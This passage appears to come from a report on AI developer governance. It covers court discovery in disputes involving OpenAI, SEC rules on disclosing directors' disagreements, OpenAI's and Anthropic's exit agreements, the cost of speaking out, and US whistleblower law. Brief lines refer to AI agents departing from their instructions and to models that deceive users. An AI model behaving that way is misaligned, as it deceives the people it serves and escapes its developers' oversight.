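OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack. Boone quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

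California disputes that last point. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the state has seen almost none of the internal messages where any dissent would appear. Discovery could settle whether anyone at OpenAI argued against resuming the tests in July. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and warnings from staff would be among the best evidence of what the company knew.

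### Delay, selection, privilege and settlement

Lawsuits are slow. Two and a half years passed between Altman's dismissal and the trial, and by then most of the directors had left and OpenAI had restructured. Developers replace their models every few months, so a court is unlikely to expose a rushed safety test before the public has used the model and moved on to the next one.

Part of the delay comes from arguments over individual documents. At Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received the memo about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. A magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to produce it but set no firm deadline. According to CTech, Musk then tried to have Sutskever held in contempt, but the magistrate declined to consider the request and set a deadline of November 5. MLex (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers upheld the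 order on October 31.

Lawyers on each side also choose exhibits to win their case rather than to give a balanced history. The public version of Sutskever's deposition jumps from page 169 to page 300. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Musk's team had handed the witness documents with passages already highlighted. A reader who sees one harsh message from a long exchange can't tell whether an apology followed. Cross-examination corrects some of this, as when OpenAI's lawyer got Sutskever to admit how little he had checked.

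Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Sutskever's lawyer, for example, told him not to repeat anything he had learned from his lawyers about who else held the Brockman memo. Privilege can also protect much of what a law firm learns in an internal investigation, so a company that wants to know the truth without publishing it has good reason to hire a law firm. Before the trial, Musk objected that OpenAI had disclosed the WilmerHale review selectively.

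Privilege and other grounds for refusing to answer have limits. Sutskever's lawyer cited privacy when she stopped him from saying what his OpenAI shares were worth. The magistrate ordered a second deposition on the subject. Sutskever gave the jury a figure seven months after he had refused to answer.

A settlement can end a case before testimony becomes public. Musk tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial began. If he had succeeded, the public might never have heard Murati's testimony, although excerpts of Sutskever's deposition were already public. Plaintiffs sue to get money or to change how a company behaves, and they can give up a public hearing in exchange for either. Companies often settle with government agencies too, usually without admitting wrongdoing.

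Litigants can request evidence from other lawsuits, so settling with one opponent doesn't guarantee that the evidence stays private. In January 2026 The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, requested Sutskever's two memos and every deposition from the Musk case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang gives OpenAI until midnight tonight to object* (2026). A judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over the depositions, MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* reported.

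Courts can bring out only what people wrote down and kept, or still remember. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email, but a copy survived and became an exhibit. Boeing's shareholders used the board's minutes against its directors. Managers who have watched the OpenAI trial may prefer to discuss the next safety dispute by phone. An employee who wants a record of an objection would do better to put it in writing.

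## When a listed company must disclose a director's disagreement

If a director resigns over a disagreement with a company whose shares trade on a US exchange, the company must disclose the disagreement within four business days, whereas a lawsuit can take years to reveal one. The company makes the disclosure on Form 8-K, which listed companies file with the SEC to report major events.

Anthropic's directors now fall under this rule because the company is listed on Nasdaq, under the ticker ANT (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). On November 19, its first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open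 in record Nasdaq debut*).

OpenAI submitted preliminary paperwork for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but it still appeared to be private in early December. Because the filing is confidential, outsiders can't yet read how OpenAI describes its safety oversight to investors.

### What Item 5.02(a) requires

Item 5.02(a) of the SEC's *Form 8-K* requires a listed company to disclose a director's disagreement when the director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement with the company on any matter relating to its "operations, policies or practices". This requirement applies only if at least one executive officer, such as the chief executive, knows about the disagreement. The item also applies when a company removes a director for cause.

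The company must give the date of the departure, list the board committees the director sat on, and briefly describe the disagreement that it believes wholly or partly caused the departure. If the director has written to the company about the circumstances, it must file that letter too. It must also show the director its account no later than the day it files, and invite a reply saying whether the director agrees. The company must file any reply within two business days of receiving it, so the director can dispute the company's account in the same public record.

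For other departures, Item 5.02(b) requires companies to disclose only the fact and the date, so they have a reason to deny any disagreement. Hewlett-Packard did this in 2006, after a dispute about leaks. Its investigators had concluded that a director had given information to the press. Thomas Perkins, another director, thought the chairman should have handled the matter privately. When the board voted to ask the suspected leaker to resign, Perkins resigned in protest.

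Hewlett-Packard reported Perkins's resignation four days after he quit the board, without giving the reason. Its lawyers had advised that he disagreed only with the chairman, not with the company. The SEC rejected this argument in *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007) because the dispute concerned the board's decision and the company's policies on sensitive information. Hewlett-Packard did not disclose more until September, after Perkins and SEC staff had started asking questions. It settled without a fine or an admission of guilt, according to the Associated Press's *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007).

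A dispute over releasing a model would fit the rule at least as well, since releasing models is central to an AI developer's operations. After the Hewlett-Packard case, the company could hardly dismiss the dispute as a personality clash between a director and the chief executive.

### A resignation over a model's release

Suppose the board of a listed AI developer votes to release a new model. One director, who sits on the safety committee, wanted two more weeks of testing. The director tells the chief executive that they are resigning over this disagreement.

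The company must file its report by the following Wednesday. The company might write only that the director disagreed with the timing of a product release. If the director replies by letter on Friday that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, the company must file the letter by the next Tuesday. The rule doesn't delay the release, so the public may already be using the model by then.

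The director decides how much a letter reveals. Akers (2018), a co-founder leaving his company's board, cited "significant differences" over the board's policies and management's accounting and business practices, but described none of them. The director in the example would help outsiders more by naming the test and saying who decided to skip it, and could do so without explaining how to get past the model's safeguards.

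How the director leaves also affects what the company must report. The table applies the form and SEC staff guidance (2017) to this example.

| What happens | What a listed company must report on Form 8-K |
|---|---|
| The director resigns and tells the chief executive that the release is the reason | The date, the director's committees, the disagreement and any letters |
| The director cites "personal reasons", and no executive officer knows of a disagreement | The resignation and its date |
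| The director gives notice that they will resign if the company releases the model | At least the notice and its condition |
| The director says they are considering resigning | Nothing |
| The company decides not to renominate the director, who serves out the term | Nothing |
| The director votes against the release and stays | Nothing |

A conditional resignation could give the director considerable leverage, because it might become public while the company still had time to postpone the release. But the company only has to disclose a real decision to resign, not a vague threat made in a meeting.

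A private company doesn't have to file a Form 8-K in any of these cases. If OpenAI had been listed in November 2023, it would have had to report that Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever were leaving the board. If they left because of a disagreement that executives knew about, OpenAI would also have had to describe the disagreement and file any replies from the directors. Toner could then have answered the company within days. Instead, she gave her first detailed account six months later.

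Even so, readers might have learned little from the filings. OpenAI could have written that the three directors left as part of a settlement, and the three might have accepted that wording. OpenAI would also not have had to explain why it dismissed Altman as chief executive, because the form requires no reason when an executive leaves. It would have had to explain his removal from the board only if that removal was for cause.

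### Why "personal reasons" can hide a dispute

Before August 2004, a company had to disclose a dispute only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked the company to make it public. Gerdes says in *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article about research on such disputes, that the SEC proposed a stricter rule in 1978 but weakened it after companies objected. After the collapse of Enron and other corporate scandals, the agency returned to its 1978 proposal. A company must now report a departing director's disagreement if an executive officer knows about it, even if the director writes nothing.

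Directors still have reasons to keep quiet. They may own shares in the company, do business with it or want seats on other boards, as Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*. The paper's evidence suggests that independent directors often obscure why they resign. *The Sound of Silence* (2024) describes cases in which companies' filings didn't mention a disagreement despite strong evidence of one.

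A company breaks the rule if an executive officer knows that a director left over a disagreement and the company's notice doesn't mention it. But if the director also wants to keep the disagreement quiet, nobody who knows about it has much reason to tell the SEC. Hewlett-Packard had to correct its account of Perkins's resignation after Perkins himself questioned it.

### What happens to companies after directors leave

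In *Boardroom brawls*, Agrawal and Chen (2017) studied disputes that did become public. They collected about 1,100 director resignations from 1994 to 2006 in which the director had written a letter, and judged that 181 arose from disputes. Gerdes reports that share prices fell significantly on average when the news came out, and fell further when the director was an insider. The companies were also more likely to lose their stock-market listing in the following year. Agrawal said companies tended to disclose the minimum, while departing directors "often don't hold back".

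These companies had already been performing poorly, so the disputes may have resulted from their problems rather than caused them. Most of the resignations also came under the old rule, so the sample probably contains too many directors who wanted a public fight. The 181 resignations came from 80 small firms, according to *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015), which cites a 2011 draft of the study. The share-price results may not apply to a company as large as Anthropic.

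Fahlenbrach and colleagues identified surprise departures without relying on directors' stated reasons. They followed independent directors at 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010 and found 7,154 departures, many of them routine retirements. They used facts such as age, other jobs, attendance and the company's performance to estimate each director's chance of staying another year. A departure counted as a surprise if that chance was above 75 percent. About 30 percent of departures met this test.

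Companies did worse in the year after a surprise departure. They were 0.4 percentage points more likely to restate their earnings because of irregularities, compared with an average likelihood of about 1.6 percent. They were also 0.9 points more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, compared with an average of 3.8 percent. After adjustment for standard risk factors, their shares returned roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less per month than those of companies that had lost no independent director. The researchers found no similar pattern after expected departures.

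These increases are large in relative terms, about a quarter for both restatements and lawsuits. But the great majority of companies that unexpectedly lost a director had neither problem in the following year.

The departures might have caused the trouble by weakening the board, or the directors might have seen trouble coming and left. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at 124 independent directors who had died. A death also removes a director unexpectedly, but not because the director foresaw bad news. Companies did not do significantly worse after these deaths, which suggests that the directors in the main sample left because they saw trouble coming. With so few deaths, though, the test could have missed a modest harmful effect.

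The study's measure of surprise also can't identify directors who left because of illness or an argument about strategy. The study measured only financial outcomes, and an AI developer could release a dangerous model without restating its earnings or facing a fraud suit. If a director of Anthropic suddenly left for "personal reasons", outsiders would have grounds to ask questions, but only weak evidence of a dispute about safety.

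### Overseers whom the rule does not cover

Anthropic's prospectus explains who controls the board, what duties the directors have to the public, and what the FTC inquiry could cost. But no item of Form 8-K requires a company to report that its researchers think a model is unsafe. Even if Anthropic had already been listed, it would not have had to file a report when Jacob Coxon resigned. A listing does, however, give employees some additional whistleblower protection.

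The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of Anthropic's directors, are not directors, so Item 5.02 would not apply if one of them quit in protest. If the Trust removed a director over a safety dispute, Anthropic would have to report the removal, but would have to explain it only if the removal was for cause.

OpenAI would have a similar gap if it kept its current structure and listed its commercial company, OpenAI Group. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the board of the nonprofit Foundation, though Kolter's committee can halt a release. The rule would probably not cover either man's resignation, but it would cover that of a Group director who resigned over advertising policy.

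Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is the listed company. SEC staff treat a change of directors as an event at the listed company, not at its subsidiaries. If a DeepMind executive resigned over a model, Alphabet would have to file only if that person was also an Alphabet director or one of the senior officers the form covers. Even then, it would not have to give a reason for an officer's departure. The rule would cover an Alphabet director who resigned over a DeepMind model, but Alphabet's directors are further from decisions about models than directors of a company that mainly builds them.

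### Would directors become less candid?

A director's letter gives outsiders a named source who has sat in board meetings, which a leak rarely does. The rule can also strengthen a director's position inside the company, because a threat to resign should carry more weight if the company would have to publish the reason.

Directors and executives may adapt to avoid disclosure. A director who wants to leave quietly can avoid telling any executive officer why, and the executives can avoid asking. A company might choose agreeable directors who are unlikely to resign in protest. A loyal director might also hesitate because a 1 percent fall in the share price of a $2 trillion company would cost its shareholders $20 billion.

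A director can argue against a release, vote against it and stay on the board without the company having to disclose the disagreement. The rule therefore gives directors little reason to hold back in meetings. It is more likely to make them guarded about why they are leaving, which seems a small drawback, since outsiders would otherwise have to learn of such disagreements from a leak or a lawsuit.

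The companies could also close some of the gaps themselves. Anthropic could promise to publish a letter from any trustee who resigns over a disagreement, and OpenAI could do the same for members of its Safety and Security Committee. Neither company would have to release meeting minutes or details of its models.

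## What speaking out costs an employee

A director who resigns from a listed company over a disagreement can have a letter of explanation published in a federal filing, but employees have no such right. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI risked losing millions of dollars for any criticism of the company.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested over time. Once equity vests, the employee has earned it, and people at technology companies generally think of it as theirs, like salary already in the bank.

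OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, which is a promise not to sue, and a non-disparagement clause. Piper (2024) revealed the terms on May 17 in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The clause barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

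The secrecy made the clause more effective. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was quiet because they were content or because they had signed. Job applicants couldn't find out what OpenAI would ask of them when they left, and an employee deciding whether to sign couldn't get frank advice from former colleagues who had already signed.

Signing was risky too. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, traces the agreements back to at least 2017 and points out that people who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation. The threat to equity seems slightly newer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff it dated from 2019, the year the company set up its for-profit arm.

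Leaked documents that Vox published on May 22 show how OpenAI got departing employees to sign a release. Its separation letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units, but in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a representative insisted on the seven-day deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to take back vested equity.

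### Who could sell shares

One former employee rejected the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his equity, but wrote that people who didn't sign could not take part in future share sales. This was nearly as serious, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange. Employees who wanted to sell generally had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell to chosen investors. Someone excluded from every tender offer might own $2 million in shares and be unable to spend any of it, while OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

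OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). In at least two of them, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell. If OpenAI held one tender offer a year under these limits, a current employee with $10 million of equity could sell it all at once. A former employee with the same amount would need five tender offers and would depend on the company's goodwill for years.

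OpenAI excluded former employees who worked for competitors from the official offers and arranged separate sales for them. It said that the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same offer, and that this had included unannounced details of its deals with Microsoft. That is a fair reason for separate sales, though the exclusion also made a job at a rival less attractive.

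Another clause let OpenAI buy back a former employee's holding at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This worried holders because they had told the tax authorities that the fair market value was zero when they received their units. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell for nothing. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over buying back equity. OpenAI's control over sales was therefore less unusual than its use of that control to prevent criticism.

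### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and Sam Altman's apology

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in the spring of 2024. He wrote that he was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME reported that by refusing, he stood to lose about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

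Kokotajlo was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined, so he was giving up the money for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, not to reveal its secrets. A few weeks later, OpenAI promised not to cancel the equity of people who had refused to sign, so he should have been able to keep his. But he could not have counted on that when he decided.

The day after Piper's article, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed".

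The documents that Vox published four days later made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day threat. Altman may have been telling the truth, since chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. Kwon's explanation is more awkward for the company, because he told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, yet OpenAI announced no change until Vox had written about it.

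Employees questioned Altman and other executives about the contract at a meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). CNBC reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees the next day, saying it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce their non-disparagement clauses. It also removed the clause from its standard exit paperwork.

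Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of former employees from agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. It has not said how many people it left out.

The memo did not settle who could sell shares. In late May, a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and had no answer by June 11. A resigning employee asked Altman on the company's Slack how anyone could trust him to develop artificial general intelligence responsibly when he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing staff.

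Later that month OpenAI conceded most of these points, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Former employees would have the same sales limits as current ones, even if they worked for a competitor, and OpenAI would not force anyone to sell at fair market value. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. OpenAI had withdrawn the harshest terms before whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the agreements in July.

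### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused the company of this in the summer of 2024. Neel Nanda, who later worked at Google DeepMind, confirmed that he had signed one when he left Anthropic in mid-2022.

Nanda had worked at Anthropic for six months and had no equity to lose. He received a cash payment for signing a separation agreement. He and the company promised not to disparage each other and to keep the agreement's existence confidential. The agreement allowed legally protected disclosures and reports to the police or regulators. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated other changes. Nanda wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the deal.

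Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included standard ones by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic now thought this practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them.

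Former employees objected that the agreements had been perfectly clear, and the wording that Nanda published supports their account. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not denying it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Anthropic released Nanda from his agreement after he asked.

Anthropic's agreements were much less coercive than OpenAI's, because people who turned down severance pay gave up money they had not earned, whereas OpenAI threatened to take money that people already had. But Anthropic's agreements could mislead the public in the same way, since nobody could tell who had signed. Once free to speak, Nanda had little to criticise. He was broadly a fan of Anthropic, and his main concern was its willingness to build more capable models and intensify the race between companies. Outsiders could not learn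 how little the clause had suppressed in his case until Anthropic lifted it.

### What the two companies promise now

In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must let people raise such concerns and disclose that the clause exists. Anthropic could still pay someone not to criticise its management, which might lead to arguments about whether a complaint concerns safety. An update that Anthropic (2026) posted in March also lets staff ask informally whether something might breach the policy, which should help those who are unsure whether they have anything to report.

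OpenAI's 2026 policy on raising concerns does not address non-disparagement, so former employees still rely mainly on the promises the company made in 2024. OpenAI says its ban on revealing trade secrets applies to former employees too.

OpenAI's policy defines retaliation broadly. It covers dismissal, demotion, and subtler treatment such as repeatedly isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to give poor performers bad reviews, but a manager could also use one to punish a critic, and the employee would have to show that the review was dishonest.

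### The value of the equity and the chance of losing it

The force of a threat to an employee's equity depends on how much the equity is worth and how likely the employee thinks they are to lose it. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. If Kokotajlo had seen a 10 percent chance of losing his $2 million in equity, his expected loss would have been $200,000.

That understates the threat to someone who has most of their wealth in one company. If $2 million was 85 percent of the family's net worth, they had about $2.35 million in total and would have had about $350,000 without the equity. One standard way to account for this, which goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, is to assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. Let W be the family's total wealth, E the equity and p the chance of losing it. The risk is then as bad as a certain loss of

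W − W^(1−p) × (W − E)^p.

The table applies this formula to Kokotajlo's reported figures. The chances are invented.

| Chance of losing the equity | Average loss | Certain loss that would be as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $407,000 |
| 50% | $1 million | $1.44 million |
| 100% | $2 million | $2 million |

A colleague with the same equity and another $20 million elsewhere would find a 10 percent risk of losing that equity about as bad as a certain loss of $209,000, roughly half the figure for Kokotajlo. The same clause can therefore keep one employee from speaking out but have little effect on a wealthier one.

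OpenAI has said it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so the chance of losing it may have been small. But employees had written warnings from the company and no way to find out how often it had carried them out, so the threat could have kept them quiet for years even if the company never acted on it.

In 2024 OpenAI greatly reduced the chance that employees would lose their equity, but the equity has since risen in value. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation*, 2024). Eighteen months later, employees were planning to sell shares at a valuation of $500 billion (Clark, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, 2025). A stake worth $2 million at the earlier valuation would now be worth about $11.6 million, or somewhat less because the company issued new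 shares. A 2 percent chance of losing $11.6 million is a larger average loss than a 10 percent chance of losing $2 million, so employees who only half believe a company's promises may still be cautious.

### Jobs, visas and lawyers

Under an ordinary contract, an employer can usually take away unvested equity by dismissing the employee, and most American technology workers are employed at will. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay that year. Shared equally among, say, 4,000 employees, that would be $1.5 million each. Dismissed employees also lose their salary and, in the United States, often their family's health insurance.

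In December 2025, OpenAI ended its six-month wait before new employees' equity began to vest. Fortune attributed the change to competition for talent and reported that the company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. The change also slightly protects a new employee who objects to a launch in their third month, when dismissal would previously have left them with no equity.

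Someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa, which ties them to a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. A sought-after researcher may find a new sponsor easily, but a dismissal can also disrupt an application for permanent residence, and a partner's right to work may depend on the same visa. An employee in this position might reasonably keep quiet about a problem that a colleague with citizenship would report.

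Legal advice is expensive, and people need it before they know whether they have a case. At a hypothetical $600 an hour, ten hours of work on an exit agreement costs $6,000, and 500 hours on a lawsuit costs $300,000. Some lawyers work for a share of the winnings, but they have little reason to take a case that is unlikely to produce much money. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute or contract provides otherwise, and a large company can afford to fight for much longer than one former employee.

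### Losing the work itself

A researcher who leaves an AI developer usually loses access to its unreleased models, its computing power and their own unpublished results. Few universities can provide a substitute. A researcher who has spent two years studying how a company's models deceive users may have to abandon the project, and confidentiality obligations may prevent them from describing it to a new employer. They also lose the evidence that would support their criticism. OpenAI treats taking company documents outside its systems as misconduct unless the law protects it, so an employee who wants to keep proof should get legal advice first.

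Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their researchers often know one another. A manager at one company can damage a candidate's chances at another with an unenthusiastic phone call, which the candidate may never hear about. A prospective employer might also wonder whether someone who publicly criticised their last company will do it again.

AI labs compete hard for talent, and public criticism does not always end a career. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI. He was already a prominent researcher, though, and his new employer had built its reputation on caring about safety. A junior engineer who criticises the whole industry, as Jacob Coxon did, has fewer potential employers.

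### How often people report retaliation

Surveys of American workers have produced very different rates of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit that studies workplace conduct, surveyed more than 6,400 American employees for its 2013 *National Business Ethics Survey*. Of those who had reported misconduct, 21 percent said they had suffered retaliation, which could range from being ignored by colleagues to being demoted. Its US figure rose to 44 percent in 2017 and 79 percent in 2020, when it surveyed more than 14,000 people in ten countries.

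Changes in the survey, or in what workers regard as retaliation, may explain part of the almost fourfold increase in reported retaliation, since employers are unlikely to have become that much more vindictive in seven years. Because the definition of retaliation is broad, even the highest figure doesn't show how likely an employee is to be fired.

About 42,000 federal workers answered a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees against unfair treatment. Of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report, about a third said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisal. The survey probably missed some of the worst cases, because people who had already lost their government jobs could not take part.

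People who exposed major frauds have reported harsher consequences. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different responsibilities. These employees had publicly accused their companies of serious crimes, which is likely to provoke a stronger reaction than a complaint to a manager.

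All of these figures rely on what employees said about their own treatment. Some may have mistaken an ordinary bad review for retaliation, while others may never have learned why they missed a promotion. The figures also come from companies and government agencies other than AI developers, where staff are harder to replace but have much more equity to lose.

### Keeping quiet without being threatened

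Many employees would hesitate to speak out even if they were sure of keeping their jobs and shares. They like their colleagues, and a public complaint about a rushed launch may embarrass a friend who worked on it all weekend. The loyal members Hirschman describes may also keep quiet and hope for improvement.

Belief in the mission can have a similar effect. An employee who thinks their company is the most careful of the AI developers may worry that criticism will help a less careful one. They may be right, but the same belief makes it tempting to excuse each new compromise. OpenAI's policy asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. This is sensible advice for most workplace disputes, but people usually think well of colleagues they like, and well-meaning people can still release a dangerous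 model.

Specialists also defer to one another. One reader, replying to Nanda's account of his agreement with Anthropic, worried that technical staff uneasy about the company's political work would conclude that policy was complicated and leave it to the executives. A policy specialist could just as easily leave a worrying test result to the engineers. Either might be the right person to speak up but assume that somebody better informed already has.

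Some employees stay silent because they think a less careful person would take their job. This argument is stronger for people with more influence. The head of a safety team might delay a launch that a successor would approve, whereas one of several hundred engineers might make no difference. It is also mainly a reason to stay at the company, and is a reason for silence only if speaking out is likely to get the person fired.

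But the argument seems equally good after every compromise, because there will always be somebody less careful, and an employee can always save their influence for a more important dispute later. Employees can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them object publicly or resign, such as the company skipping a test it had promised to run, and by telling someone they trust.

### What makes it cheaper to speak

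Speaking out is easier for employees who have money, particularly money their employer no longer controls. According to Fortune (2024), the Japanese investor SoftBank offered in December 2024 to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock from current and former staff, and hundreds of them could sell up to $10 million each. People who have sold that much can pay a lawyer and live without a salary for years. They may still have valuable unvested shares, but losing those shares would no longer endanger their home.

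A stock-market listing also weakens the employer's control. Insiders often have to wait some months after the listing, but they can then sell vested shares on the exchange without an invitation to a tender offer. Anthropic's employees should eventually benefit from this, but OpenAI's will have to wait until their company lists.

A firm job offer provides income and some protection against a bad reference. It can also help immigrants if the new employer will sponsor them. Employees without savings or an offer may need outside support. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, and its Contact Hub connects employees with specialised nonprofits and lawyers who work for free. A lawyer can tell them which protections apply, how to document a problem lawfully and what to do if the company retaliates.

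The Signals Network, a nonprofit, offers whistleblowers legal and psychological support and, in some cases, temporary safe housing. Psst, another nonprofit, lets technology workers deposit information in an encrypted digital safe and looks for others with similar concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone.

Free legal advice would have been very useful to an OpenAI employee with seven days to sign an exit agreement, but it could not have replaced millions of dollars in lost equity. One reader of Kokotajlo's forum posts asked how much he had given up and suggested trying to raise a substantial part of it from donors. Kokotajlo described the equity and said his family was doing fine. Donors might be able to do this for one well-known researcher, but they could hardly do it for hundreds of employees with stakes that large.

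## Legal protection and financial rewards for whistleblowers

Unlike donors, the law can make a company compensate a whistleblower it has punished, and can give the whistleblower a share of the company's fine. American law does both for people who report financial fraud, but offers much less to people who report dangerous AI.

A researcher at a large AI developer in San Francisco might believe that colleagues skipped a pre-launch safety test that the company had promised in its published safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so skipping the test would have broken the law.

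### Telling a manager, a regulator or a reporter

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which predates the AI industry, gives the researcher the broadest protection. It forbids employers in any industry from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause for the suspicion but doesn't have to be right. The researcher's report could therefore be protected even if the team had actually run the test under another name.

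The manager may already know about the skipped test, perhaps because the manager ordered employees to skip it. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knows of the violation. In that case, a bartender had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages that the owner already knew about.

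The table applies the main American laws to the skipped test.

| Law | Telling a manager | Telling a government agency | Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| SB 53's own whistleblower rules | Protected, if the researcher is a "covered employee" | Protected on the same condition, if the agency is the state attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
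| Sarbanes-Oxley | Protected at a listed company, if the researcher reasonably suspects fraud on investors or a breach of SEC rules | Protected on the same conditions | Not protected |
| Dodd-Frank | Protected only if the researcher has also reported a possible securities violation to the SEC | Protected if the agency is the SEC and the report concerns a possible securities violation | Not protected |

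The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. A skipped safety test is not securities fraud by itself, but it could be part of it if the company had told investors that it ran every test in its framework. Employees of Alphabet and Meta already had this protection when Anthropic's employees gained it with their company's listing in November 2026. OpenAI's employees would not have it until their company listed.

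The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can go straight to federal court and win double back pay, and the employer doesn't have to be a listed company. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court unanimously decided that these remedies are only for people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he reported them to the SEC. Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, so he could not sue under Dodd-Frank.

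Under the ruling, an employee who raises a problem only with their manager, as most companies would prefer, has no Dodd-Frank protection. A lawyer might therefore advise the researcher to write to the SEC on the same day they tell their manager, if the facts support a securities complaint at all.

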